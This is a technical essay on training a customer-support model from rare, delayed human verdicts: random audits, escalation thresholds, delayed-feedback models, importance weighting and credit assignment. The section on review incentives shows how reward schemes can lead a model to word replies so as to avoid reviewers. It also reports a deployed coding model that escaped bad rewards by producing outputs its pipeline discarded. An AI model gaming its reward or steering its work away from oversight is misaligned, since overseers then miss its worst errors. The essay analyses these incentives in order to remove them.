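Suppose the desk draws 1% of the unescalated replies by chance each day and has reviewers judge them after the customer has received them. That is 97 replies, of which about two will be faulty. Each audited reply stands for 100, because each had one chance in 100 of selection. This is inverse-probability weighting. If the audit finds $k$ faulty replies, the estimated rate for the whole desk is

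$$\hat r = \frac{90 + 100\,k}{10{,}000}$$

On average $k$ is 1.94, so the estimate averages 2.84%, the true rate. But a single day's estimate is very noisy, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The audit finds no faulty replies on roughly one day in seven, and the estimate is then 0.9%. If it finds three, the estimate is 3.9%.

The desk can reduce the noise by auditing more replies, combining several days of audits, or concentrating on replies that look risky. Suppose a risk score puts 150 of the 194 faulty replies in the riskiest tenth of replies. The desk audits 5% of that tenth, giving each audited reply a weight of 20, and 0.5% of the rest, giving each a weight of 200.

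| Audit of the unescalated replies | Reviews per day | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, at random | 97 | 1.39 |
| 10%, at random | 970 | 0.42 |
| 1% at random, 30 days combined | 97 | 0.25 |
| Targeted, with a good risk score | 92 | 1.08 |
| Targeted, with a useless risk score | 92 | 1.87 |

The targeted audit is as precise as about 160 untargeted reviews if the score is good. With a useless score, it is less precise than the plain random audit, because most of the faulty replies are in the group with weight 200, where each one found moves the estimate by two points. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, as long as every reply has a known chance of selection above zero. Combining 30 days looks best in the table, but it assumes that the model and the customers' questions stay much the same for a month.

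Developers can use the same weights to train a reward model, counting each escalated verdict once and each audited verdict 100 times. This corrects the bias but wastes much of the data. A common measure of effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 103, although the desk collected 397 verdicts. The 97 audited replies dominate the training, and one careless verdict among them counts as much as 100 verdicts on escalated replies.

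In other fields, random selection can harm people. Chien and colleagues point out that someone who gets a loan by chance may end up with a damaged credit record. Auditing a reply that the customer has already received takes only the reviewer's time, so this objection matters little here. A bigger worry is that reviewers who know a reply was picked at random and is probably harmless will skim it. Mixing audited replies into the ordinary queue without marking them would help.

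### Filling in the missing labels

Several proposed remedies do without random audits and rely on assumptions about the unlabelled cases instead.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested trusting experts where they are consistent. Their method uses a model of the experts' past decisions to estimate the chance that a case's label will be revealed. If that chance is below 5%, the method takes the experts' prediction as the true label. It uses inverse-probability weights for the other cases. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county learns the outcome only if a call worker orders an investigation. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers confidently dismissed few calls. It did help on data with partly artificial labels, which the researchers had built to contain many such calls.

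The method assumes that consistent experts are right. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), warns that experts can also agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone are not enough to tell which is the case. The assumption is even weaker for the support desk, because an unescalated reply has usually passed a rule rather than an expert's review. The method would therefore treat any errors the rule misses as correct.

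Chang and Wiens instead alternated between estimating the probable label of each untested case and refitting the model to those estimates. Their method also uses each case's probability of being tested. They chose it partly because inverse-probability weights become very unstable when that probability is close to zero. However, it still learns nothing about cases that had no chance of being tested.

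Customers' reactions are another possible source of labels. A customer who copies an answer probably liked it, but a satisfied customer may also do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a copied answer as one that the user both liked and was inclined to copy, and estimate the two probabilities separately. They prove that their training objective is unbiased if those estimates lead to the true probabilities of each combination. That condition is hard to meet because the copying rate alone doesn't determine how many answers users liked. If users copy 20% of some kind of answer, they may have liked 20% and copied all of those, or liked 40% and copied half. The experiments simulated users' inclination to copy, so they don't show that the method separates these two explanations for real users.

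*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes an evaluation method called contraction, which exploits differences between decision-makers. It takes the cases of a lenient judge, who releases many defendants, and uses an algorithm to choose which of those defendants to detain to match a stricter judge's release rate. A company could imitate this by randomly assigning messages to shifts that escalate 3% or 10% of replies, then using the reviewed 10% to test other rules for choosing which 3% to escalate. The replies outside the 10% would still have no verdicts. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) comments on methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for estimating a system's performance from data that the existing decision process selected.

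### Rewards that encourage or discourage review

A training procedure also has to do something with the replies that have no verdict, and the easiest choice is to give them a reward of 0. The effect depends on the other rewards. Suppose an approval earns 1, an edit −0.2 and a rejection −1. The average escalated reply then earns

$$\frac{210(1) + 60(-0.2) + 30(-1)}{300} = 0.56$$

which is better than 0. If the model's wording can influence escalation, for instance because the rule looks for expressions of doubt, training will tend to make such wording more common, and reviewers will waste time on good replies. If an approval earns 0 instead, the average is −0.14. Training now favours confident wording that keeps replies away from reviewers. In both schemes a reply that a reviewer would reject does better unreviewed, at 0 instead of −1, so the replies most in need of review have the most to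 gain from avoiding it.

Leaving unreviewed replies out of the training batch doesn't remove the incentive to avoid review. An omitted reply has the same effect on the update as a reviewed reply with an exactly average score, whose advantage is zero. Avoiding review is therefore still favored when a reply would score below average, and a deployed coding model did avoid bad rewards by producing examples that its training pipeline discarded.

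Research on monitored decision processes, in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time, frames this more cleanly. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks a hidden reward as "unobservable" rather than as zero. In one example, the agent can press a button that turns monitoring on but carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the reward without pressing the button, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares this to a task that stays the same when the supervisor leaves the room. It also treats outcomes that no amount of exploration can reveal as the worst possible. For the support desk, this would mean sending a reviewer every kind of reply that audits can never cover.

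Weighted audits also remove the incentive to avoid escalation, on average. Suppose an unescalated reply has a 1% chance of being audited, and the audit's reward is multiplied by 100. A reply that reviewers would reject earns −1 if the rule escalates it. If not, it earns −100 one time in 100 and 0 otherwise, which also averages −1. This holds only if auditors are as strict as the usual reviewers. But such rare, large rewards add noise to training. A reward model trained partly on audits could give a steadier reward for every unreviewed reply, but the policy could then exploit the model's errors.

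### Escalation as an action with a cost

If the model itself may choose to escalate, developers can put a price on the choice. Suppose that a good reply earns 1, a bad one earns −9 and review costs 0.5. A reply with probability $p$ of being good has an expected reward of

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

if the model sends it unreviewed. Escalating it earns −0.5, so sending is better only when $p$ is above 85%.

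This calculation gives the model no credit for what happens after review. If the reviewer makes sure the customer gets a good reply, escalation is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the company, and the threshold rises to 95%. A model trained to use the 85% threshold would send a reply with a 90% chance of being good, for an expected reward of 0, even though escalating it would have been worth 0.5.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the general rule for the case in which review always fixes the problem. If review costs $c_\ell$ and an error costs $c_w$ more than a correct action, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below

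$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

In the example an error costs 10 more than a good reply, so this again gives 95%. Reviewers make mistakes too, however. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied a small model that can hand its work to a larger one, and the same mathematics applies to a human reviewer. If the helper is right with probability $q$, a handoff costs $\gamma$ and an error costs $L$, the threshold at the end of the small model's answer is

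$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the desk's threshold falls back to 85%.

All these thresholds require an estimate of $p$ from the model. The estimates need to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the replies given a 95% chance of being good are in fact good. Shaikh proved a bound on the extra cost in terms of calibration error, and concluded that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated escalation rule. Confident mistakes are the most damaging failures, and selective review hides them because a reply with an estimate above the threshold goes straight to the customer without a verdict. A random audit of these replies would catch some of the mistakes.

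Shaikh's theory allows the small model to hand over partway through an answer. In a first test with two coding models, this worked better at the same cost than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over. The test confirmed two of the theory's three predictions, but it used a fixed threshold instead of the full stopping rule.

### How well models learn to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that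 its fitted threshold was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. When the prompt omitted the rule's accuracy, models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

The researchers then set the cost of an error at four times the cost of escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. Stating this in the prompt barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose share of correct choices rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting the model also reason at length first raised the share to 78.8%, and the same combination took GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the cost calculation raised it to 100%, even on the film data, which was held out of training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the fine-tuned model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. Comparing costs seems easy to teach,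 while estimating $p$ seems to be the hard part.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate, simple model to estimate $p$ for content moderation. Its inputs include the probabilities the language model gave each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of text examples, the method escalated 148 cases, compared with 331 for the best older measure of uncertainty, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38. On short videos, the cost fell from $37 to $22 with GPT-4o-mini but did not change with Qwen3-14B.

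The dollar figures probably overstate the benefit. The published cost formula adds the cost of every missed error and subtracts the cost of every caught one, which counts the saving twice. If the reported results follow that formula, both methods caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the text examples. Counting each missed error and each review once gives about $123 for the new method and $219 for the old one, compared with $127 for never escalating. The new method caught a similar number of errors with fewer than half the reviews, but it saved little money over never escalating in this example, where a review cost almost two thirds as much as an error. The method also learned from examples that all had correct answers, which a company with verdicts only on escalated outputs would not have.

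There is less evidence on rewarding a model directly for correct escalation. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) proposed this for financial compliance, with each task labeled by whether the model should escalate it. In two small pilots with the same settings and eight test tasks, the model before training escalated all the tasks it should have in one pilot and half of them in the other. Preference training on answer quality then appeared to halve that share in the first pilot and double it in the second. A version of the training designed to teach escalation produced no measurable change.

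## Theory: rare and late verdicts

A pilot with eight test tasks cannot detect a small improvement, and the support desk's 300 verdicts a day are only somewhat better. If the true approval rate is 70%, a single day's rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so it will often come out near 67% or 73% even when the model has not changed.

### How many verdicts it takes to see an improvement

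Suppose a new version of the model raises the approval rate from 70% to 72%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of verdicts the desk needs on each version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.70(0.30) + 0.72(0.28)\bigr]}{(0.72-0.70)^2} \approx 8{,}070$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 300 verdicts a day, each version takes up the whole review queue for 27 days. Smaller improvements take far more verdicts to detect. A rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 verdicts per version, but a rise from 70% to 71% takes about 32,600, or more than three months of reviews.

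Training doesn't have to wait for this kind of proof. Many small, noisy updates can improve the model if they point in the right direction on average, although the company can't tell for weeks whether they do. The noise also slows training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, even with fresh data, they need large batches to see progress when they train Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on users' responses.

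### Bigger batches, reward models and pooled verdicts

Averaging over four times as many verdicts halves the noise in an update. This adds no bias if the current version wrote all the replies, but the desk needs four days to collect 1,200 verdicts. Making more updates per round of data collection could save time, but according to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested.

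In live use, each message also gets only one reply, so there are no other replies to the same message to use as a baseline. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracted the average reward of the whole batch. With 128 outputs per update, answering 128 maths problems once each gave accuracy within 0.5 points of answering 32 problems four times each. This result is encouraging for live verdicts, though maths answers are easier to grade consistently than support replies. The method also had to give every output equal weight. When longer outputs counted for more, long failures dominated the updates, and responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

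A baseline can also account for how hard each message is. If a predictor that uses only the customer's message explained 20% of the variation in verdicts, comparing versions would take about 6,460 verdicts per version instead of 8,070. The baseline adds no bias, because it doesn't depend on the reply.

A reward model reduces the number of verdicts needed far more, because it can score all 10,000 replies a day. This almost eliminates sampling noise, but scoring more replies does not reduce the reward model's own errors. If the model overrates the new version's phrasing by three points, the desk will see an improvement that isn't there.

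Pooling verdicts from ten similar desks would cut the 27 days to less than three, but reviewers at different companies have different standards. Suppose one desk approves 80% of replies and another approves 60% of equally good ones. If each supplies half the verdicts, the pooled rate is 70%. If the lenient desk's share rises to 60%, the pooled rate rises to 72%, the improvement the company was looking for, even though the model hasn't changed. Randomly assigning messages to versions within each desk prevents this mistake when comparing versions, but it doesn't stop the trained model from drifting towards an average taste that suits neither desk. Jackson and colleagues are exploring the opposite approach, tailoring Composer to organisations whose code differs from the general pattern.

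### Learning while verdicts are pending

How much a delay hurts learning depends on whether the situation is stable. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) measures the harm as regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always using the best single option. The key quantity in its results is $G^*$, the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once. If every verdict at the support desk took three days, $G^*$ would be about 900.

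In the stable case, each option's results come from a fixed distribution, and delay only adds to the regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G^*_i]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the average reward lost by using option $i$ once instead of the best option, and $G^*_i$ is the largest number of outstanding verdicts on that option. If the desk is choosing between two versions whose approval rates differ by 10 points, the delay reduces approvals by at most 900 × 0.1 = 90, however long the desk runs. To achieve this bound, Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of verdicts for each option and feed them to an ordinary learning algorithm. If the algorithm selects an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps using that option until a verdict arrives. This works because any verdict on an option is as informative as any other when the distribution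 is fixed.

If the results can change arbitrarily over time, the order of the verdicts matters and the queue no longer works. Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the algorithm, each waiting for its own verdict before making another decision. With 900 verdicts outstanding, the desk would need 901 copies, each learning from a tiny part of the data. If the regret bound without delay grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the delay multiplies it by $\sqrt{901}$, or about 30. The true penalty could be smaller, since they proved no matching lower bound for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices. Later work, such as *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), extends the theory to decisions with several steps.

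A real support desk falls between these cases. Questions about refunds may stay the same for months, but a product recall can change the traffic overnight. The analysis of the stable case also assumes that the delay is independent of the outcome. This is probably false for human reviewers, who can approve an obviously good draft in seconds but may ask a colleague about a doubtful one.

### When silence becomes a label

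Suppose 200 of a day's 300 verdicts have arrived by the evening, and 140 of them are approvals. Once all 300 are in, 210 will be approvals, a rate of 70%. Counting the missing verdicts as approvals gives 80%, and counting them as rejections gives 47%. Leaving them out gives the correct 70%, but only because the late verdicts have the same approval rate as the early ones. If reviewers took longer to reject, so that 160 of the first 200 verdicts were approvals, leaving out the missing ones would give 80%, even though the final rate was still 70%.

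Some systems treat a lack of response as a rejection within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source code completion system modelled on Cursor Tab. The system records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. That is enough time to read the end of a line but perhaps not a 20-line function, so the rule may train the model to keep its suggestions short. The reported experiment used a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how often the rule records a rejection while a programmer is still reading.

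Advertisers have dealt with this problem for longer. A customer may buy something up to a month after seeing an advertisement, and nobody informs the advertiser that a customer has decided not to buy. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle proposed using two models, one for whether the customer will buy and one for how long it will take. If $p$ is the chance of an eventual purchase and the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing no purchase after a time $e$ is

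$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda e}$$

The first term covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy but haven't yet. According to *Display advertising* (2017), developers fit the mixture by maximum likelihood, so a recent lack of response does not count as a definite "no".

The same formula could apply to a tool that records when an operator uses a draft but records nothing when the operator ignores it. Suppose operators eventually use 70% of drafts, after 24 hours on average. A draft still unused after 12 hours has a 59% chance of being used later. After three days the chance is 10%, so treating silence as a rejection is usually right.

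In the advertising data behind *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of purchases and other conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. A model that waited 30 days to be surer of its labels would be badly out of date. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes another method, which records a "no" immediately and adds a second, positive example if a purchase follows. Every late "yes" then appears once as a "no" and once as a "yes", so a true rate of $p$ appears as $p/(1+p)$, and 70% looks like 41%. Developers can correct this distortion if they know its form.

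The choice of delay model also matters. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) found that delays in advertising have long tails, differ between advertisers and change over time. Reviewers' delays could easily do the same when staff go on holiday or the queue grows. A company can avoid most of this guesswork by making reviewers explicitly approve, edit or reject each output, as long as it records undecided cases as pending.

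### Old verdicts and importance weights

Even a correct label may apply to a version of the model that has since been replaced. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a verdict that takes three days applies to a version about 14 releases old. Such a verdict is no longer on-policy, which biases the policy gradient, as Jackson and colleagues note in the earlier article on Cursor Tab. If reviewers rejected an old version's replies for giving the address of a closed depot, and the current version no longer gives it, penalizing that address further does little good. The old rejections also contain no information about the mistakes the current version makes instead.

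The standard correction is importance weighting. Suppose an older version wrote a reply of $T$ tokens. If the older version gave the token at position $t$ a probability of $q_t$ and the current version gives it $p_t$, the reply's weight in training is

$$w = \frac{p_1}{q_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{q_2}\cdots\frac{p_T}{q_T}$$

Each reply is weighted by its probability under the current version of the model divided by its probability under the old version that wrote it, so a reply that has become twice as likely counts twice. This correction is exact on average if the old version had some chance of writing every reply the current one might write.

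A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small changes compound. If every token in a 400-token reply has become 1.01 times as likely, the weight is $1.01^{400}$, or about 53. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.018. One reply with a weight of 53 in a batch of 300, with all the other weights equal to 1, reduces the effective sample size to about 40. Real ratios vary from token to token. If they scatter independently around 1 by about 10%, a batch of 300 such replies has an effective sample size of only five or six.

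Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that effective sample size reliably collapsed before training did. A common precaution is to cap the weights. With a cap of 8, a reply that should count 53 times counts only 8 times, which makes the update less noisy but no longer exact. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) also identifies large whole-output weights as a source of noise and proposes another form of capping.

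Developers can avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. Hu and colleagues point out that this corrects the choice of each token in its context, but the old version also wrote the context. They bound the remaining error by

$$2A_{\max}\Bigl(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Bigr)^2$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest distance between the two versions' next-token probabilities at position $t$. With the same drift per token, doubling the length of a reply quadruples the bound. Hu and colleagues therefore drop an entire output if its average drift exceeds a threshold.

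All these weights require the probabilities the old version assigned to each token when it wrote the reply. Recomputing them later may give different values, because serving and training software often produce slightly different results for the same model. A company that may want to train on late verdicts should therefore store each token's probability with the reply.

### What clipping discards

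GRPO and related algorithms limit the effect of each ratio by clipping. For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, they maximise

$$\min\bigl(rA,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once a token from an approved reply has become more than 1.2 times as likely, the expression stops changing and the token no longer contributes to the update. The same happens to a token from a rejected reply once its ratio falls below 0.8. With fresh data this prevents a single batch from changing the model too much. With stale data, many ratios are outside the range before the update begins.

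A limit on ratios also allows rare tokens much smaller changes in probability than common ones. Clipping removes a token that rises from a probability of 1% to 1.3%, a ratio of 1.3, but keeps one that rises from 80% to 95%, a ratio of 1.19. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, examined 90 million training tokens and found that clipping mostly removed tokens at points where the model was unsure what to write next, including words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that often begin a new step of reasoning. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on data at least 256 updates old, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens, compared with 0.05% for fresh data.

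With the limits removed altogether, training on old data worked well at first, sometimes matching training on fresh data, but then collapsed. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found something similar with a wider range, from 0 to 5. Early learning recovered, but penalties on tokens to which the current model already gave very low probability made training unstable. *BAPO* (2025) adds that the model's outputs lose variety faster as data gets older, which leaves fewer alternatives to learn from.

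Zheng and colleagues replaced the fixed limits with M2PO, which averages the squared logarithm of the ratios in a batch, counting only tokens that ordinary clipping could affect. It then removes the most extreme tokens until the average falls below 0.04. When training the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO removed only 0.06% of tokens.

### How much staleness training has tolerated

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on training with old data give very different results depending on the correction used. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with ordinary GRPO and found that it collapsed sooner when the data was older. Before each collapse, successive updates pointed in similar directions, so errors accumulated. Their correction shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. With this change, results were close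 to those with fresh data.

When the effective sample size falls, Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They also use a baseline designed to minimise noise. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) uses simpler per-token weights, capped at 2.

The table gives staleness in training updates.

| Experiment | Correction | Age of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
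| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary GRPO | 8, 16 or 32 | Collapse near update 220, 150 or 130 |
| Huang and colleagues | Whole-output weights, capped at 8 | Up to 10 | Collapse |
| Huang and colleagues | Adjusted learning rate and baseline | Up to 128 | Stable |
| Pan | None | Up to 95 | Accuracy below 30% |
| Pan | Token weights, capped at 2 | Up to 95 | Accuracy of 76–79% after 100 updates |
| Hu and colleagues | Token weights, drifted outputs dropped | About 4 | Stable for 6,000 updates |
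| Hu and colleagues | The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model | About 8 | Stable for 1,450 updates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ordinary clipping | At least 256 | 2.6 to 10.6 points below fresh data |
| Zheng and colleagues | M2PO | At least 256 | From 0.5 points below to 3.6 above GRPO on fresh data |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed with data 8 updates old in one experiment but survived data 256 updates old in another, so something besides the data's age must matter, probably including the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the data. In two small Llama models, training remained stable when the product of the two was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so doubling the interval required halving the learning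 rate. A lower rate could also just postpone the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, cutting the rate to a tenth moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At a rate slightly below that tenth, training was stable for about 1,400 updates.

Software errors could also explain some of the disagreement. Pan found that clipping had never taken effect in one set of runs, because the code compared the current model with itself instead of with the older model that wrote the outputs. Three other problems in the set-up affected the comparison or its interpretation, and fixing them removed most of the apparent advantage of the method he was testing. His own stable result covers only 100 updates, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments one alternative looked sound until it collapsed near update 1,200. Zheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which can hide a later decline.

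Almost all these experiments used automatically graded maths problems, so they tested old data without the noise of human verdicts. They also measured the data's age in updates, whereas a company counts versions, each of which may include many updates. If each of the 14 newer versions is one update, a three-day-old verdict is 14 updates old, well within the range that the better corrections handled. If each version is 20 updates, the verdict is 280 updates old, slightly beyond the ages tested.

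Discarding late verdicts would avoid the problem but could introduce another bias. In *DORA* (2026), outputs that finished after a model update had a pass rate of 55.6%, compared with 58.9% for those that finished before it. The gap came from difficulty rather than age. Harder problems needed longer outputs, which took more time to finish, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that filtering completed outputs can bias training towards shorter, easier examples. A support desk that ignored every verdict more than a day old would probably lose many of its hardest cases.

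The desk would do better to release new versions less often. In five hours it collects only about 60 verdicts, too few for a useful update. If it released a version every three days, each update could use about 900 verdicts, and a three-day-old verdict would be about the version just before the current one.

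## Theory: which decision earned the verdict

Even a quick verdict on a draft from the current model is a single judgement on about 400 tokens, and for an agent working through a long task, it may cover tens of thousands. Credit assignment means deciding which parts deserve the reward or the blame. Developers need to know which turn (one complete message or tool call) mattered, and which tokens within it.

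### One reward for every token

Suppose the support desk's model settles a disputed refund in 40 turns. At turn 3 it looks up the refund policy for the wrong country. The other 39 turns are sensible given what that search returned, but the refund is too large and the reviewer rejects it. Under the desk's crude reward, the rejection has an advantage of −0.7. The simplest procedure applies −0.7 to every token in all 40 turns, so training makes the 39 reasonable decisions less likely as well as the bad one.

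*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives almost the same example, in which a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The same problem occurs when the outcome is good. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask clarifying questions, notes that when a conversation contains one useful question and one redundant question, both receive the same advantage.

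Over many tasks, these errors partly cancel. A harmless step that occurs in nearly every task gets a reward of 0.3 in the 70% of tasks that reviewers approve and −0.7 in the 30% that they reject, so its average reward is zero. The wrong lookup occurs mostly in rejected tasks, so its average is negative. Giving every step in a task the same reward is therefore right on average, but the model learns slowly from it.

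For example, suppose the model chooses equally often between two ways of searching for a policy. One finds the right page 95% of the time and the other 85%, and a wrong page lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. The approval rates then differ by only four points, say 72% and 68%. By the formula for comparing two proportions, detecting that difference takes about 2,050 verdicts on each search method, or two weeks of the desk's reviews. If somebody checked the retrieved pages directly, about 140 pages from each method would be enough.

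The problem probably gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for each action is 100 times noisier in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. But elsewhere in the survey, Zhang says that no universal multiplier exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related. The survey also describes experiments in which agents trained on one reward per task fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

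### Why group comparisons suit deployment badly

GRPO, the method that compares several outputs for the same prompt, has this problem and another one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the method with four attempts at one maths question, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

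With one reply per customer message, the group's average is the reply's own reward, so $R_i-\bar R$ is zero whether the reviewer approves or rejects the reply, and the model learns nothing. The desk could ask reviewers to judge four drafts of every reply, but its 300 verdicts would then cover only 75 messages. If each draft independently had a 70% chance of approval, all four would get the same verdict about a quarter of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups either.

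One alternative is to subtract the average reward of the whole batch, as Hu and colleagues did. In one of their tests, a model could run Python code while solving maths problems. Under GRPO, it stopped using the tool within about 200 updates. Under their method, it still made 3.25 calls per problem after 600 updates, and its average score was 37.0%, compared with 30.3% under GRPO. Their method also weights and filters outputs differently from GRPO, so subtracting the batch average may not be why the model kept using the tool.

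A batch average ignores how hard each message is. Suppose 40% of the desk's messages concern refunds and the rest concern deliveries, and that 40% of refund replies and 90% of delivery replies are approved. The overall average is 70%, so every approved reply has an advantage of 0.3. With a separate average for each kind of message, an approved refund reply gets 0.6 and an approved delivery reply gets 0.1, which better reflects how surprising each approval was.

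Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep such an average for every prompt. After each answer they move the estimate $\hat v$ towards the new reward $r$:

$$\hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v + \eta\,(r - \hat v)$$

The rate $\eta$ is larger when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered that prompt, so out-of-date results lose weight faster. The advantage is $r-\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the estimate from before the update, so the baseline does not depend on the reply. On five sets of hard maths problems, the method scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO on average. Xu and Ding's prompts recur, but customers rarely send the same message twice, so the desk would have to keep its averages by type of question instead.

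Developers can also generate the missing group of attempts later. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that get one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. The system saves a copy of the files before the assistant starts. After the feedback arrives, it restores those files and has the assistant attempt the task seven more times. A frozen version of the original model uses the feedback and the first attempt to write a scoring guide, then scores the new attempts against it. Training compares the seven new attempts with each other. It leaves out the user's score because the model's scores tend to be higher, and mixing the two would distort the average.

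Tan and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several attempts beats making a single attempt when the best attempt's advantage over a typical one is more than twice the largest scoring error. If the best of seven attempts would be 0.15 better than a typical one, scoring errors must stay below 0.075 for this guarantee to hold. An error that raises all the scores equally doesn't change which attempt is picked.

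On a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks, the method raised the average score during deployment by 10.66 points over the untrained model, compared with 5.63 for training on the live attempts alone. On 2,000 office tasks, the method raised the score by 4.54 points, while training on live attempts alone lowered it by 0.44. A language model with a hidden marking scheme played the user, so no human verdicts were involved. The method restores the comparison that GRPO needs, but it still gives each attempt one score for all its steps, so it cannot single out a bad lookup at turn 3.

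### Value estimates and redistribution

To separate the turns, developers can estimate the chance of approval before and after each one. A turn's credit is the change in that estimate, and the last turn's credit also includes the verdict. For the rejected refund, the estimates might look like this:

| Turns | Estimated chance of approval afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first turn | 0.70 | |
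| 1–2: reads the complaint and the order | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 3: looks up the wrong country's policy | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| 4–39: works out the refund | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 40: submits it, and the reviewer rejects it | 0 | −0.22 |

The credits add up to −0.70, the advantage of the whole task, and most of the blame now falls on turn 3. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is right even if the estimates are wrong, but a poor estimator puts the blame on the wrong turns. If it didn't detect that the policy was for the wrong country, its estimate might stay at 0.72 until the end, and all the blame would fall on turn 40.

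The estimates usually come from a second network called a critic, which learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished task. The critic also provides a baseline, so training needs only one attempt per prompt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents this way, updating the critic more often than the policy. *Li²SAO* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, reports that an untrained critic is a major bottleneck early in training and that extensive pretraining of it was essential. The support desk would have to train its critic on 300 verdicts a day, or on old tasks done by a different model.

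A change in the estimate can also reflect luck. If the customer becomes angry after turn 5 for reasons unrelated to the model, the predicted chance of approval falls, which lowers the credit given to turn 5. Over many similar conversations the luck averages out, but the critic's errors do not.

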